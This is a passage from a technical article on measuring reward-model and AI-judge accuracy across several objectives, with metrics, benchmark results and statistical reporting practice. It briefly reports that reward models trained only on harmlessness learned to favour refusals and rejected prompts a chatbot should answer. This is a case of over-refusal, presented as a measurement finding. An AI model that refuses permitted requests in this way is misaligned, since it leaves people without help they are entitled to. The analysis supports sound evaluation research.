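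A high joint accuracy doesn't guarantee a high scalarised accuracy. Both scores are right on pair 4, but with equal weights the combined gap is −0.2, so the model picks the wrong answer overall. On pair 3, with weights of (0.25, 0.75), the combined score is right even though the helpfulness score is wrong.

*VA-Judger*, a reward model for generated video with sound, is trained in a way meant to prevent errors like the one on pair 3. *VA-Judger* (2026) points out that a model may pick the right winner even when its scores for separate qualities don't support the choice. Each human label in its data includes the qualities that justified the preference. During training, half of the reward depends on picking the preferred clip and half on ordering the clips correctly on those qualities.

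Real models can also score each objective accurately but combine the scores poorly. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several reward model designs for answers to questions about images. In one design, they trained the helpfulness and harmlessness scores first, froze them, and then trained a small network to combine them. In another, they trained everything together. On pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least four points, the two designs had similar accuracy on helpfulness (96.5% and 98.2%) and the same accuracy on harmlessness (98.2%). But accuracy on the weighted score was 86.8% with frozen scores and 98.7% with joint training. GPT-4o supplied the labels and the weights, so the second design was better at reproducing GPT-4o's trade-offs, which may differ from people's.

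A similar gap appears between AI judges, which are language models prompted to compare answers. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 21 judges in pairs. When two judges agreed on every attribute for which both gave a stable verdict, they still picked different overall winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. The 14.5% could arise because judges weight the attributes differently or because they consider attributes that the comparison left out.

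A scalarised accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports the weights and how they were chosen. Reporting it for a range of weights would be better still. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) tests language models on two objectives this way, using eleven pairs of weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The same sweep would work for a reward model, and in the example above it would show that the result depends on the weights.

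### Why conflicting pairs matter

In the example, pairs 2, 4 and 5 are conflicting pairs, because people judged one answer more helpful and the other more harmless. On pairs 1 and 3, one answer is better on both objectives.

Suppose that in every test pair, one answer is better on every objective. A model could then learn a single quality score, report it as both helpfulness and harmlessness, and get 100% accuracy on each. Its joint accuracy would also be 100%, but the test would not show whether the model can tell the two objectives apart.

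When only a few pairs conflict, overall accuracy may not show whether a model has separate scores or one notion of quality. Suppose that 10 pairs in 100 conflict, and that a model with one notion of quality ranks the other 90 correctly. It gets exactly one of the two objectives right on each conflicting pair, so its mean accuracy is 95% and its joint accuracy is 90%. A model with separate scores, each wrong on a random 5% of pairs, also has a mean accuracy of 95% and a joint accuracy of about 90%. The models differ clearly on the conflicting pairs alone, where joint accuracy is 0% for the first and about 90% for the second.

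Ten per cent is a realistic share of pairs on which criteria conflict. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected labels for 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. Annotators compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie on any criterion. They preferred one answer on one specific criterion and the other answer on another in only 225 pairs (10.2%). The share is low in large part because a tied label can't conflict with another label, and annotators called a tie on 94.6% of the safety comparisons and 72.4% of the truthfulness comparisons.

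A tester without labels for both objectives on the same pairs can still catch some models that rely on a single notion of quality. This requires two groups of prompts, one where a given habit is right and one where it is wrong. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small single-score models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, or both. The models trained only on harmlessness were right 98.67% of the time on test prompts where a chatbot should refuse, but 5.76% of the time on prompts from the same source where it should answer. They had apparently learned to favour refusals, and a tester who used only the first group would have thought them nearly perfect.

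Training one score on both halves didn't solve the problem. Tanwar and Atanasova took the test items that at least one specialised model got right. The mixed model also got an average of about 57% of these right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. The models were versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are very small by current standards, so larger ones may lose less.

### The three metrics in Multi-Crit

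The *Multi-Crit* benchmark (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly conflicting pairs to test whether AI judges can follow one criterion at a time. Each item is a prompt about an image, with two AI-written answers and human labels on up to five criteria. On open-ended prompts, the criteria are completeness, visual grounding (referring to details in the image), factuality, expressiveness and clarity. On reasoning problems, they are visual grounding, logic, factuality, exploration of alternatives and efficiency.

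In one item, the task is to retell a comic panel for a blind listener without mentioning the labels that name the characters. Answer A follows the instruction and conveys the point of the exchange. Answer B describes more of what is visible but gets the colours of the characters' shirts wrong. The annotators preferred A on completeness and factuality, and B on visual grounding. The item therefore has two conflicting criterion pairs, because visual grounding conflicts with both completeness and factuality.

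The benchmark has three metrics. Let X be the set of items, C(x) the criteria labelled for item x, y(x, c) the answer that people preferred on criterion c, and ŷ(x, c) the answer that the judge picked. Pluralistic accuracy is Xiong and colleagues' name for joint accuracy:

PAcc = (1/|X|) Σ_{x∈X} 1[ŷ(x, c) = y(x, c) for every c in C(x)].

The other two use only X*, the items with at least one conflict. Let P(x) be the conflicting criterion pairs in item x. Trade-off sensitivity is the share of these items where the judge picks different answers for at least one conflicting criterion pair:

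TOS = (1/|X*|) Σ_{x∈X*} 1[ŷ(x, c) ≠ ŷ(x, d) for some (c, d) in P(x)].

The conflict matching rate is the share of all conflicting criterion pairs where the judge is right about both criteria:

CMR = Σ_{x∈X*} Σ_{(c,d)∈P(x)} 1[ŷ(x, c) = y(x, c) and ŷ(x, d) = y(x, d)] / Σ_{x∈X*} |P(x)|.

A judge that picks A for the comic panel on all three criteria is right on two of them but gets zero on every metric. A judge that picks B on completeness and grounding and A on factuality is also right on two. It still fails on pluralistic accuracy, but it passes on trade-off sensitivity and matches one of the two conflicts.

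In the five-pair example, X* contains pairs 2, 4 and 5. The model ranks pairs 2 and 4 correctly on both objectives. On pair 5 it ranks A higher on both, so it misses the conflict. Pluralistic accuracy, trade-off sensitivity and the conflict matching rate are all 2/3 on these three pairs.

With only two objectives, pluralistic accuracy on the conflicting pairs always equals the conflict matching rate. Trade-off sensitivity can be higher, because it doesn't require the model to pick the correct response on each objective. If the model's scores on pair 4 had the opposite signs, it would wrongly rank A as more helpful and B as more harmless. Trade-off sensitivity would stay at 67%, but the conflict matching rate would fall to 33%.

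The chance level for trade-off sensitivity rises with the number of criteria, because a judge fails on an item only if it picks the same answer on every criterion. A judge that guesses at random on each criterion scores 50% with two criteria, 75% with three and 94% with five. A high score is therefore not evidence of good judgement on its own, but a low score shows that the judge tends to pick the same answer on every criterion. The conflict matching rate has a chance level of 25% regardless of the number of criteria, and a judge that applies a single notion of quality to every criterion scores zero.

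### What Multi-Crit found

Xiong and colleagues started with 3,538 pairs of answers. They removed most pairs whose answers differed greatly in length, and reasoning pairs where only one answer was correct. They also asked GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-3.7-Sonnet which answer was better overall, and discarded the pairs on which all three agreed. Nine PhD students then labelled the rest, three per item. The researchers kept a label only if all three students agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie.

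A last round of filtering favoured items with conflicts. The benchmark has 425 prompts with 1,425 criterion-level judgments. At least one conflict appears in 315 of the prompts (74%), with 782 conflicting criterion pairs in total. The benchmark is a much harder test than a random sample of answers would be. It may be especially hard for the three models that did the filtering, which were also among the 25 tested.

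The table shows results for five of the 25 on the 299 open-ended prompts.

| Judge | Mean accuracy | Joint accuracy | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflict matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.67% | 32.78% | 64.56% | 43.11% |
| GPT-4o | 69.57% | 31.44% | 66.02% | 44.91% |
| GPT-5 | 68.51% | 29.77% | 62.62% | 38.52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.39% | 9.41% | 36.14% | 17.28% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.17% | 18.06% | 16.50% | 8.38% |

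OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest mean and joint accuracy. It also led on the 126 reasoning prompts, with a mean accuracy of 80.85% and a joint accuracy of 53.17%. Some of its errors were noise, since taking a majority vote on each criterion over several runs raised its joint accuracy to 37.12% on open-ended prompts and 57.94% on reasoning prompts.

The last two rows compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, with UnifiedReward-7B, a version of it that its developers fine-tuned as a judge. Mean accuracy is almost the same for both. The fine-tuned model's joint accuracy is nearly twice as high, but its conflict matching rate is half as high. On more than 80% of the prompts with conflicts, UnifiedReward-7B picked the same answer on every criterion.

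Joint accuracy can rise in this way because 93 of the 299 open-ended prompts have no conflict. A judge with a single notion of quality that was right on all 93 would have a joint accuracy of 31.1%, close to o4-mini's, without resolving any conflicts. Only 17 of the 126 reasoning prompts have no conflict, so such a judge could reach at most 13.5% there. UnifiedReward-7B's joint accuracy on reasoning was indeed lower than the original model's (11.90% against 16.67%), even though its mean accuracy was higher.

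Xiong and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned judges' weak results to training on overall preferences. The UnifiedReward-7B figures fit this explanation, but the other fine-tuned judges had more mixed results. One of them, R1-Reward, improved on the same original model in all three metrics on open-ended prompts.

Results also depend on whether the judge is asked about one criterion at a time, as in the figures above, or about all of them at once. When the team asked GPT-4o about all the criteria at once, its conflict matching rate on open-ended prompts fell from 44.91% to 26.35%, barely above chance, while its joint accuracy fell only slightly, from 31.44% to 30.10%. GPT-5 improved on both measures. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its AI judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs, to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression on one quality influences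 judgments of the others.

Mikhailov and colleagues found a much smaller difference between the two ways of asking. Asking separate questions changed average agreement with human labels by 0.2 points when judges gave only a verdict, and lowered it by 3.0 points when they also explained their verdicts. But a halo effect like GPT-4o's would barely change this average, because it covers all pairs and only a tenth of them conflict.

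*Multi-Crit* tests prompted general models and fine-tuned judges, all of which write out a verdict. None is a reward model that outputs a vector of scores, although the same labels and metrics would work for one. Newer models have superseded the ones in the table. Mikhailov and colleagues published their results a year later, but the twelve judges they tested are also from 2025 or earlier. The best of them, Gemini-2.5-Pro, matched 68.8% of the labels, compared with 66.0% for always giving the most common label for each criterion. The judges did badly partly because they picked a winner in many pairs that annotators had called a tie. Neither benchmark shows how well the best models of late 2026 handle conflicts.

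### Joint accuracy falls as objectives are added

Adding an objective can't raise joint accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, because the model must also get the new label right for a pair to count as correct. If a model's errors on different objectives are independent, joint accuracy is the product of the per-objective accuracies, or aᵐ for m objectives that each have accuracy a.

| Accuracy on each objective | 2 objectives | 3 objectives | 5 objectives | 10 objectives |
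|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 70% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% (chance) | 25% | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% |

A joint accuracy of 60% on five objectives implies about 90% accuracy on each objective, which is slightly better than the 89% or so implied by a joint accuracy of 80% on two objectives.

This arithmetic explains most of the gap in *Multi-Crit*. The open-ended prompts have 1,000 labels between them, or about 3.3 each. If o4-mini's errors were independent, its mean accuracy of 69.67% would give a joint accuracy of about 0.6967^3.3, or 30%. Its actual joint accuracy was 32.78%. On reasoning, the same calculation gives about 49%, and the actual figure was 53.17%. o4-mini therefore did slightly better than expected from its accuracy on single criteria, although Xiong and colleagues present the low joint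 accuracies as evidence that even the strongest models struggle to follow several criteria consistently.

The conflict matching rate is better evidence of a problem. It always involves two criteria, so if errors were independent, it would be roughly the square of the mean accuracy. For o4-mini on open-ended prompts, that would be 49%, and the measured rate was 43.11%. For UnifiedReward-7B, it would be 30%, and the measured rate was 8.38%. A judge with a single notion of quality makes errors that are far from independent, because on a conflicting pair it is wrong about one criterion exactly when it is right about the other.

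The number of objectives can also depend on how a dataset handles missing labels. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) define 21 dimensions for judging answers about images, but label each training pair on only the three most relevant to the question. A model that was right 90% of the time on every dimension, with independent errors, would have a joint accuracy of 73% over three labelled dimensions and 11% over all 21.

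To compare datasets, a tester could report joint accuracy next to the product of the per-objective accuracies, which shows whether errors on different objectives tend to occur on the same comparisons. The tester could also compute joint accuracy for every combination of two objectives and average the results, so that each joint accuracy covers two objectives in every dataset.

Other all-or-nothing scores have the same problem. Chen and colleagues also report Acc+, which counts a sample as right only if the model correctly ranks every pair of answers in it. Acc+ falls as the number of answer pairs per sample grows, even if the model has only one objective.

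## How is accuracy computed over a whole dataset?

To compute accuracy over a dataset, a tester chooses the pairs, decides which option in each pair is correct, scores the options, averages the results and estimates the uncertainty. Each of these choices can change the reported accuracy by several points for the same model.

### Choosing the pairs

Some pairs are much harder than others. For each prompt, the benchmark RM-Bench has three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one, differing in length and formatting, which gives nine pairs. In easy pairs the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in hard pairs the wrong answer does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, an open reward model, got 88.9% on easy pairs, 71.9% on normal ones and 42.1% on hard ones, for an average of 67.6%. Without the hard pairs, it would have averaged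 80.4%.

Ordinary preference datasets differ in the same way. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) measured how similar the two answers in each pair are and found many more near-duplicates in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. An accuracy of 70% on one may therefore not mean the same as 70% on the other.

Ai2's *RewardBench* measures ordinary pairwise accuracy in four main categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so chance accuracy is 25%.

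| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that it is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | It matches the majority result of many attempts, and a person has checked it |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that a chatbot should decline |
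| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, while the others answer an altered version |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as "red" for a colour of the rainbow |

About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions people had asked chatbots. The labels mostly record correctness under these rules rather than anyone's preference. The team also avoided conflicts between objectives. For prompts with precise instructions, all four answers come from the same language model, because it isn't clear whether a poor answer that obeys the constraint beats a good one that breaks it. The benchmark therefore shows little about how a multi-objective model trades one quality against another. Because the right answer in the safety domain is the refusal, a model would do well there just by favouring refusals.

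Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a score of 95.0 on the old benchmark for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which scored 76.5 on the new one. Part of the drop comes from having three wrong answers instead of one, but the pairs themselves must also be harder for the model. In the five domains with a single right answer, it picked that answer on an average of 74.5% of prompts. Its pairwise accuracy there is at most 91.5%, which is below 95.0 and assumes that each failure involved only one of the three comparisons.

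Developers may also have tuned their models to the old benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks were less closely correlated for other developers' models than for their own, which they take as a possible sign of such tuning.

In Malik and colleagues' ranking, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads with 84.1, although it gets only 66.3% on precise instructions. *Skill-RM* (2026) still listed it at 84.1 in June 2026, ahead of Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B (82.3), which judges answers against written criteria. The general-purpose models in Malik and colleagues' ranking, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5), date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

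### Pairs on which models disagree

Most pairs in a fixed benchmark don't help to compare two good models, because both get them right. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead look for the pairs on which models disagree most. They took 1,000 prompts, generated five answers to each with language models from a pool of 20, and scored the answers with ten reward models. They then rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For models A and B and answers y₁ and y₂, the disagreement is

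D = |[s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂)] − [s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂)]|.

If A prefers y₁ by 0.5 and B prefers y₂ by 0.3, D is 0.8. For each of the 45 combinations of two models, the team kept the ten pairs with the largest D, for a total of 450 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which answer in each pair was better, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a ranking.

The new ranking differs sharply from RewardBench 2. The table covers the seven models for which both sources give figures.

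| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Agreement with the judge on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 91.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 26.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 44.1% |

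The top model on RewardBench 2 came last of all ten, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of pairs. This agreement is measured on pairs that two models order in opposite ways, so it isn't an accuracy on ordinary pairs. Exactly one of the two models agrees with the judge on each such pair, so the average over all models has to be near 50% (it was 49.9%). If two models disagree on 5% of ordinary pairs, and one of them is right on a quarter of those, its overall accuracy is only 2.5 points lower than the other's.

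The judge's verdicts seem fairly reliable. On a sample of 200 disputed pairs, Claude agreed with the majority vote of three researchers 94.5% of the time, and two other AI judges agreed almost as often. The ranking was also stable across five runs with different prompts and answers.

It's less clear that the ranking measures the same thing as RewardBench 2. In one of the team's examples, someone asks what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, and both answers debunk the myth of mass suicide. Skywork preferred the shorter answer and the judge preferred the more detailed one. Luo and colleagues call this kind of choice a length bias, but a reader in a hurry might also prefer the shorter answer. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether an answer is correct, so a model could do well there and still have unusual length preferences.

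The rescaling may also matter, because a single extreme score shrinks the gaps between a model's other scores. The pairs with the largest D would then mostly be ones where the other model is very confident. If confident choices are usually right, this favours the model with the wider spread.

### Leakage between training and test prompts

A model can look accurate because it trained on the test prompts. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that the Skywork developers removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The cleaned dataset has about 80,000 pairs.

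Leakage can also happen within a single dataset. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs. If a developer puts a random 10% of all pairs in the test set, the chance that the other five pairs from a test pair's prompt are also all in the test set is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Almost every test pair therefore shares its prompt with a training pair. If the model was trained on A beating B and B beating C, it can correctly rank A above C without learning anything that carries over to a new prompt. Keeping all pairs from the same prompt in the same split avoids this.

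New prompts help only until developers can train on them. Luo and colleagues rewrote prompts from existing benchmarks to make leakage less likely. Another option is to keep the test data private. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, raised the share of private data in its index of AI decision-making from 25% to 45% in November 2026.

The source of the answers can also give some reward models an advantage. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built from, so the team drew its answers from 20 different models.

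### Turning ratings into labels

Many datasets contain ratings, which testers have to convert into pairs. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each answer on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also gave it an overall score. Wang and colleagues describe two common conversions, which label as preferred either the answer with the higher overall score or the one with the higher average rating on the four qualities.

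The rule for turning ratings into a preference can decide which answer wins. Suppose HelpSteer's five ratings (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) are 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 for answer P and 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 for answer Q. P wins on helpfulness, but Q has the higher mean (3.2 against 2.8) because it is longer and more complex. A reward model that prefers P is therefore correct if the rule compares helpfulness and incorrect if it compares means.

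Pairs with equal ratings become ties, and testers often drop them. Some also drop pairs with a small gap between the ratings, which raises accuracy because these pairs are the hardest. Suppose a model is right on 65% of 400 pairs with a gap of 1, 75% of 300 pairs with a gap of 2, 85% of 200 pairs with a gap of 3, and 95% of 100 pairs with a gap of 4. Its accuracy is 75% over all 1,000 pairs, but about 82% if the pairs with a gap of 1 are dropped.

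| Smallest gap kept | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 75% |
| 2 | 600 | 82% |
| 3 | 300 | 88% |
| 4 | 100 | 95% |

Wen and colleagues reported accuracies of up to 98% for *Pragma-VL* on pairs with a gap of at least four points. These figures probably overstate how well the model would do on all pairs.

There is a decent reason to drop close pairs, which is that their labels are the least reliable. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a will measure

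a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a model's true accuracy is 90% and 20% of the test labels are flipped at random, its measured accuracy is 74%. Random errors in the training labels usually lower accuracy less. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained four models on each. In 14 of the 16 cases, the model kept at least 88% of its best accuracy. Flipping 30% of the test labels would lower a model's measured accuracy from 90% to 66%, which is 73% of the original figure.

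Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked existing labels with a separate reward model. It scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and in HelpSteer its scores for the two answers were often nearly equal. Djuhera and colleagues interpret many of the disagreements as bad labels, although some are presumably the reward model's own mistakes. For training, they kept only the pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label. Filtering a test set this way would be circular, because it would remove the pairs that similar reward models get wrong.

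A tester can avoid choosing a cutoff by reporting accuracy separately for each rating gap.

### Scoring and order effects

The reward models described so far score each answer separately, so it doesn't matter which one comes first. An AI judge that reads both answers together may favour one because of its position.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the right answer both times on 70 pairs, the wrong answer both times on 10, and whichever answer comes first on the other 20. If the right answer always comes first, the judge's accuracy is 90%. If it always comes second, accuracy is 70%. Averaging over both orders gives 80%, and counting a pair as correct only when the judge is right both times gives 70%. Randomising the order also gives about 80%, but it doesn't show that the judge's choice changes with the order on 20 pairs.

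Artificial Analysis now tests for this directly with AA-Symmetry, which presents 120 questions in several equivalent forms, for example with the options reordered or their labels swapped, and measures how consistent a model's probabilities are. Luo and colleagues also showed their judge two numbered answers at once, so running each pair in both orders would be a useful check on their ranking.

Malik and colleagues asked each general-purpose model to pick the best of four answers and, separately, to rate each answer from 1 to 10. The ratings often tied, so a model that gave the right answer and one wrong answer the same top rating got half a point. For each model, the team reported the higher of the two scores. This is reasonable when nobody knows the best prompt, but it gives these models two chances at a high score.

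### Pooled and grouped averages

Suppose one annotator labelled 90 pairs, and a model orders 80% of them correctly. Another labelled 10, and the model orders 40% of those correctly. Pooling all the pairs gives (72 + 4)/100, or 76%. Averaging within each person first gives (80% + 40%)/2, or 60%. In general, with n_g pairs and accuracy a_g in group g, and G groups,

pooled accuracy = Σ n_g a_g / Σ n_g, and grouped accuracy = (1/G) Σ a_g.

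Pooled accuracy estimates how often the model is right on a random pair from the dataset. Grouped accuracy estimates how often it is right on a random pair from a randomly chosen person. The grouped figure is usually better for measuring how well a model serves people, since someone who labelled nine times as many pairs doesn't matter nine times as much. Neither average shows that the model does worse than chance for the second person, so a tester should also report the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group.

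The same choice arises for prompts. A prompt with nine ranked answers produces 36 pairs, and a prompt with two answers produces one, so pooling gives the first prompt 36 times the weight of the second.

Whether task categories are weighted equally or their prompts are pooled can change which model scores higher. RewardBench 2 gives each domain equal weight. On the five domains with a single right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.2% and QRM-Gemma-2-27B averages 75.4%. Pooling the same 1,763 prompts gives 80.4% for Gemini and 83.0% for QRM. Pooling favors QRM because it is far better at focus, which has 495 prompts, while Gemini is far better at precise instructions, which have only 160.

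Unequal weights can matter just as much. In the version of RewardBench that Wang and colleagues used, four categories had a weight of 1 and the fifth, made up of older test sets, had a weight of 0.5. ArmoRM scored 89.0, just behind a much larger 340-billion-parameter model at 89.3. With equal weights, ArmoRM would have led 87.5 to 87.1.

Pooling the labels gives more weight to objectives with more labels. If a model gets 70% on 9,000 helpfulness labels and 90% on 1,000 harmlessness labels, its pooled accuracy is 72%, while the mean of its two accuracies is 80%.

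An average can also hide changes that cancel out. *Patterning in Practice* describes a training change meant to make a reward model less biased. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 52.6%, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, so the overall average rose by only 1.7 points.

Papers may use the same benchmark name for different calculations. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each RewardBench 2 prompt into three pairwise comparisons and uses only the maths and safety domains. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the ties domain and sets aside 100 prompts from each remaining domain to develop its method, leaving 1,263 for testing. Neither paper's figures are directly comparable with the official scores.

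### Confidence intervals

A test set is a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different accuracy. For N independent pairs and accuracy a, the standard error is

SE = √(a(1 − a)/N),

and the 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors either side. At 75% on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.37 points and the interval is 75% ± 2.7 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs.

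Small groups have wide confidence intervals. The top model's 66.3% on RewardBench 2's 160 precise-instruction prompts has an interval of about ±7 points. Its average over the five domains with a single right answer has an interval of about ±2 points, and the precise-instruction domain contributes half of that average's variance. Small groups often make grouped averages less precise in this way. In the example of the two annotators, the interval is about ±8 points for the pooled figure and ±16 for the grouped one.

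Several pairs from one prompt provide less information than the same number from different prompts. If a model misunderstands a question, it will probably get several of that question's pairs wrong. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between results on the same prompt, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 250 prompts with four pairs each, and ρ is 0.3. The factor is 1.9, so the interval widens by a factor of √1.9, from ±2.7 to ±3.7 points. If the four results for each prompt were always the same, there would be only 250 independent observations, and the interval would be ±5.4 points. *RM-OPD* counts 10,782 RM-Bench samples, but these come from only 1,198 prompts with nine pairs each.

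A tester who doesn't know ρ can use a bootstrap. This means drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs of each drawn prompt together, recalculating accuracy, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. If each annotator labelled many pairs, the tester should resample annotators too. Adding a flipped copy of every pair, as *RewardUQ* does for calibration, doubles the number of rows but adds no information.

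### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Suppose model 1 gets 75% on 1,000 independent pairs and model 2 gets 77%. If the models were scored on different samples, the difference would be 2 ± 3.7 points, which is compatible with no difference. When both models score the same pairs, this margin is usually too wide, because a pair that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other.

A paired test looks only at pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Let b be the number that only model 2 gets right and c the number that only model 1 gets right. If the models are equally good, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

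z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

If the models were equally good, z would fall beyond about ±1.96 less than 5% of the time. In this example, b − c must be 20. If b is 40 and c is 20, z is 2.6, which is good evidence that model 2 is better. If b is 170 and c is 150, z is 1.1, which is not. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a reader needs at least b and c, or the results for each pair, to run this test. When prompts have several pairs each, the tester can bootstrap the difference in accuracy by prompt instead.

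None of these intervals account for how accuracy varies with the choice of dataset. The top model on RewardBench 2 has an interval of a couple of points on that benchmark, but it came last on Luo and colleagues' disputed pairs.

### What to report with an accuracy figure

A reader needs to know:

- where the prompts and answers came from, and whether the training data included any of the prompts
- who or what supplied the labels, and how the tester turned ratings into pairs
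- how many pairs the tester dropped, including ties and small rating gaps
- how many answers the model chose between, and the accuracy of random scoring
- which score or combination of scores ranked the answers, with any weights
- for judges that read the answers together, how the tester handled their order
- whether the average is pooled or grouped, with the size and accuracy of each group
- the number of pairs, prompts and annotators, and an interval that allows for repeated prompts
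- for a comparison of models, the result of a paired test

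## Does high accuracy mean each objective and its weight were learned?

Per-objective accuracy depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher, so a reward model can rank pairs well on every objective and still combine its scores badly. Any increasing transformation of an objective's scores, such as doubling them or taking their exponential, preserves their order and so leaves accuracy on that objective unchanged. But a weighted sum also depends on how far apart the two answers' scores are on each objective, so the transformation can change which answer scores higher overall.

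In the five-pair example, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores are each right on 80% of pairs, and their equally weighted sum is right on 40%. If a developer triples every harmlessness score, accuracy on each objective stays at 80%. The combined gap changes from 0.1 to −0.1 on pair 3 and from −0.2 to 0.6 on pair 4. Both signs now match the overall labels, so the accuracy of the equally weighted sum doubles to 80%.

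A developer who fits the weights to overall labels afterwards can undo this change, because the sum depends only on each weight multiplied by its score. Dividing each score by its standard deviation over a fixed set of answers would also make the weights easier to compare.

No choice of weights can undo a transformation that stretches some gaps between scores more than others. Suppose one pair of responses has helpfulness scores of 0 and 1, and another has scores of 3 and 4. Both gaps are 1, but taking exponentials changes them to about 1.7 and 34.5. The helpfulness scores might then determine which response is preferred in the second pair, regardless of harmlessness, while having little effect in the first.

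Bradley–Terry training sets a scale because larger score gaps imply more confident predictions, so rescaling the scores can change log loss even when accuracy stays the same. But the scale reflects how consistently people choose. If annotators agree on 73% of typical helpfulness comparisons and 95% of typical harmlessness comparisons, the fitted gaps will be about 1 and 3. Harmlessness will then have about three times the influence in an equally weighted sum, even if nobody thinks it is three times as important.

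### Fixing the scale with degrees of preference

In the driving example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' study of individual agents, a change of units can easily reverse a choice. When efficiency is weighted twice as heavily as sustainability, the highway totals −5.4 and the city route −5.6, so the highway is chosen. Halving the sustainability scores, from −1.2 to −0.6 for the highway and from −2.0 to −1.0 for the city route, changes the totals to −4.8 for the highway and −4.6 for the city route, so the city route is chosen. Accuracy on both values stays the same, because the highway is still the more sustainable route and the city route is still the more efficient one. Any reduction of more than a quarter in the sustainability scores reverses the choice.

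This is why the team trains on degrees of preference. For each value, the label for a pair of routes is

y = exp(A(τ)) / (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′))),

where A is the true score on that value and τ and τ′ are the two routes. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, but here y measures how much better one route is, rather than the probability that somebody chooses it. The highway's sustainability score is 0.8 higher, so its label is about 0.69. With the halved scores, the label would be about 0.60. A label that recorded only which route was more sustainable would be the same in both cases.

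The training loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals y, which means the gap between its scores equals log(y/(1 − y)). The team's proof that this recovers the true scores up to an added constant covers only the routes in the training data. It also requires a network that can represent the true reward, in addition to the conditions mentioned earlier.

According to another proposition, the weighted sum ranks the routes correctly for every set of weights if each value's learned scores equal its true scores multiplied by a positive number b, plus a constant. The constant can differ between values, but b must be the same for all of them. Halving the scores for both values in the driving example gives totals of −2.8 and −2.7, so the highway still wins. Halving the scores for only one value breaks the condition.

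The team also proves that if a value's reward is a linear function of p features, comparisons among p + 1 suitably varied routes are enough to recover it exactly, including on routes outside the training data. This is a best case, since a developer usually doesn't know whether the reward is linear or which routes to compare.

Estimating y from human ratings could easily violate the common-scale condition. If raters use all of 1 to 5 for efficiency but only 3 and 4 for sustainability, the efficiency scores will have larger gaps for reasons unrelated to the routes, though accuracy on each value could still be perfect.

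### Recovering weights in simulation

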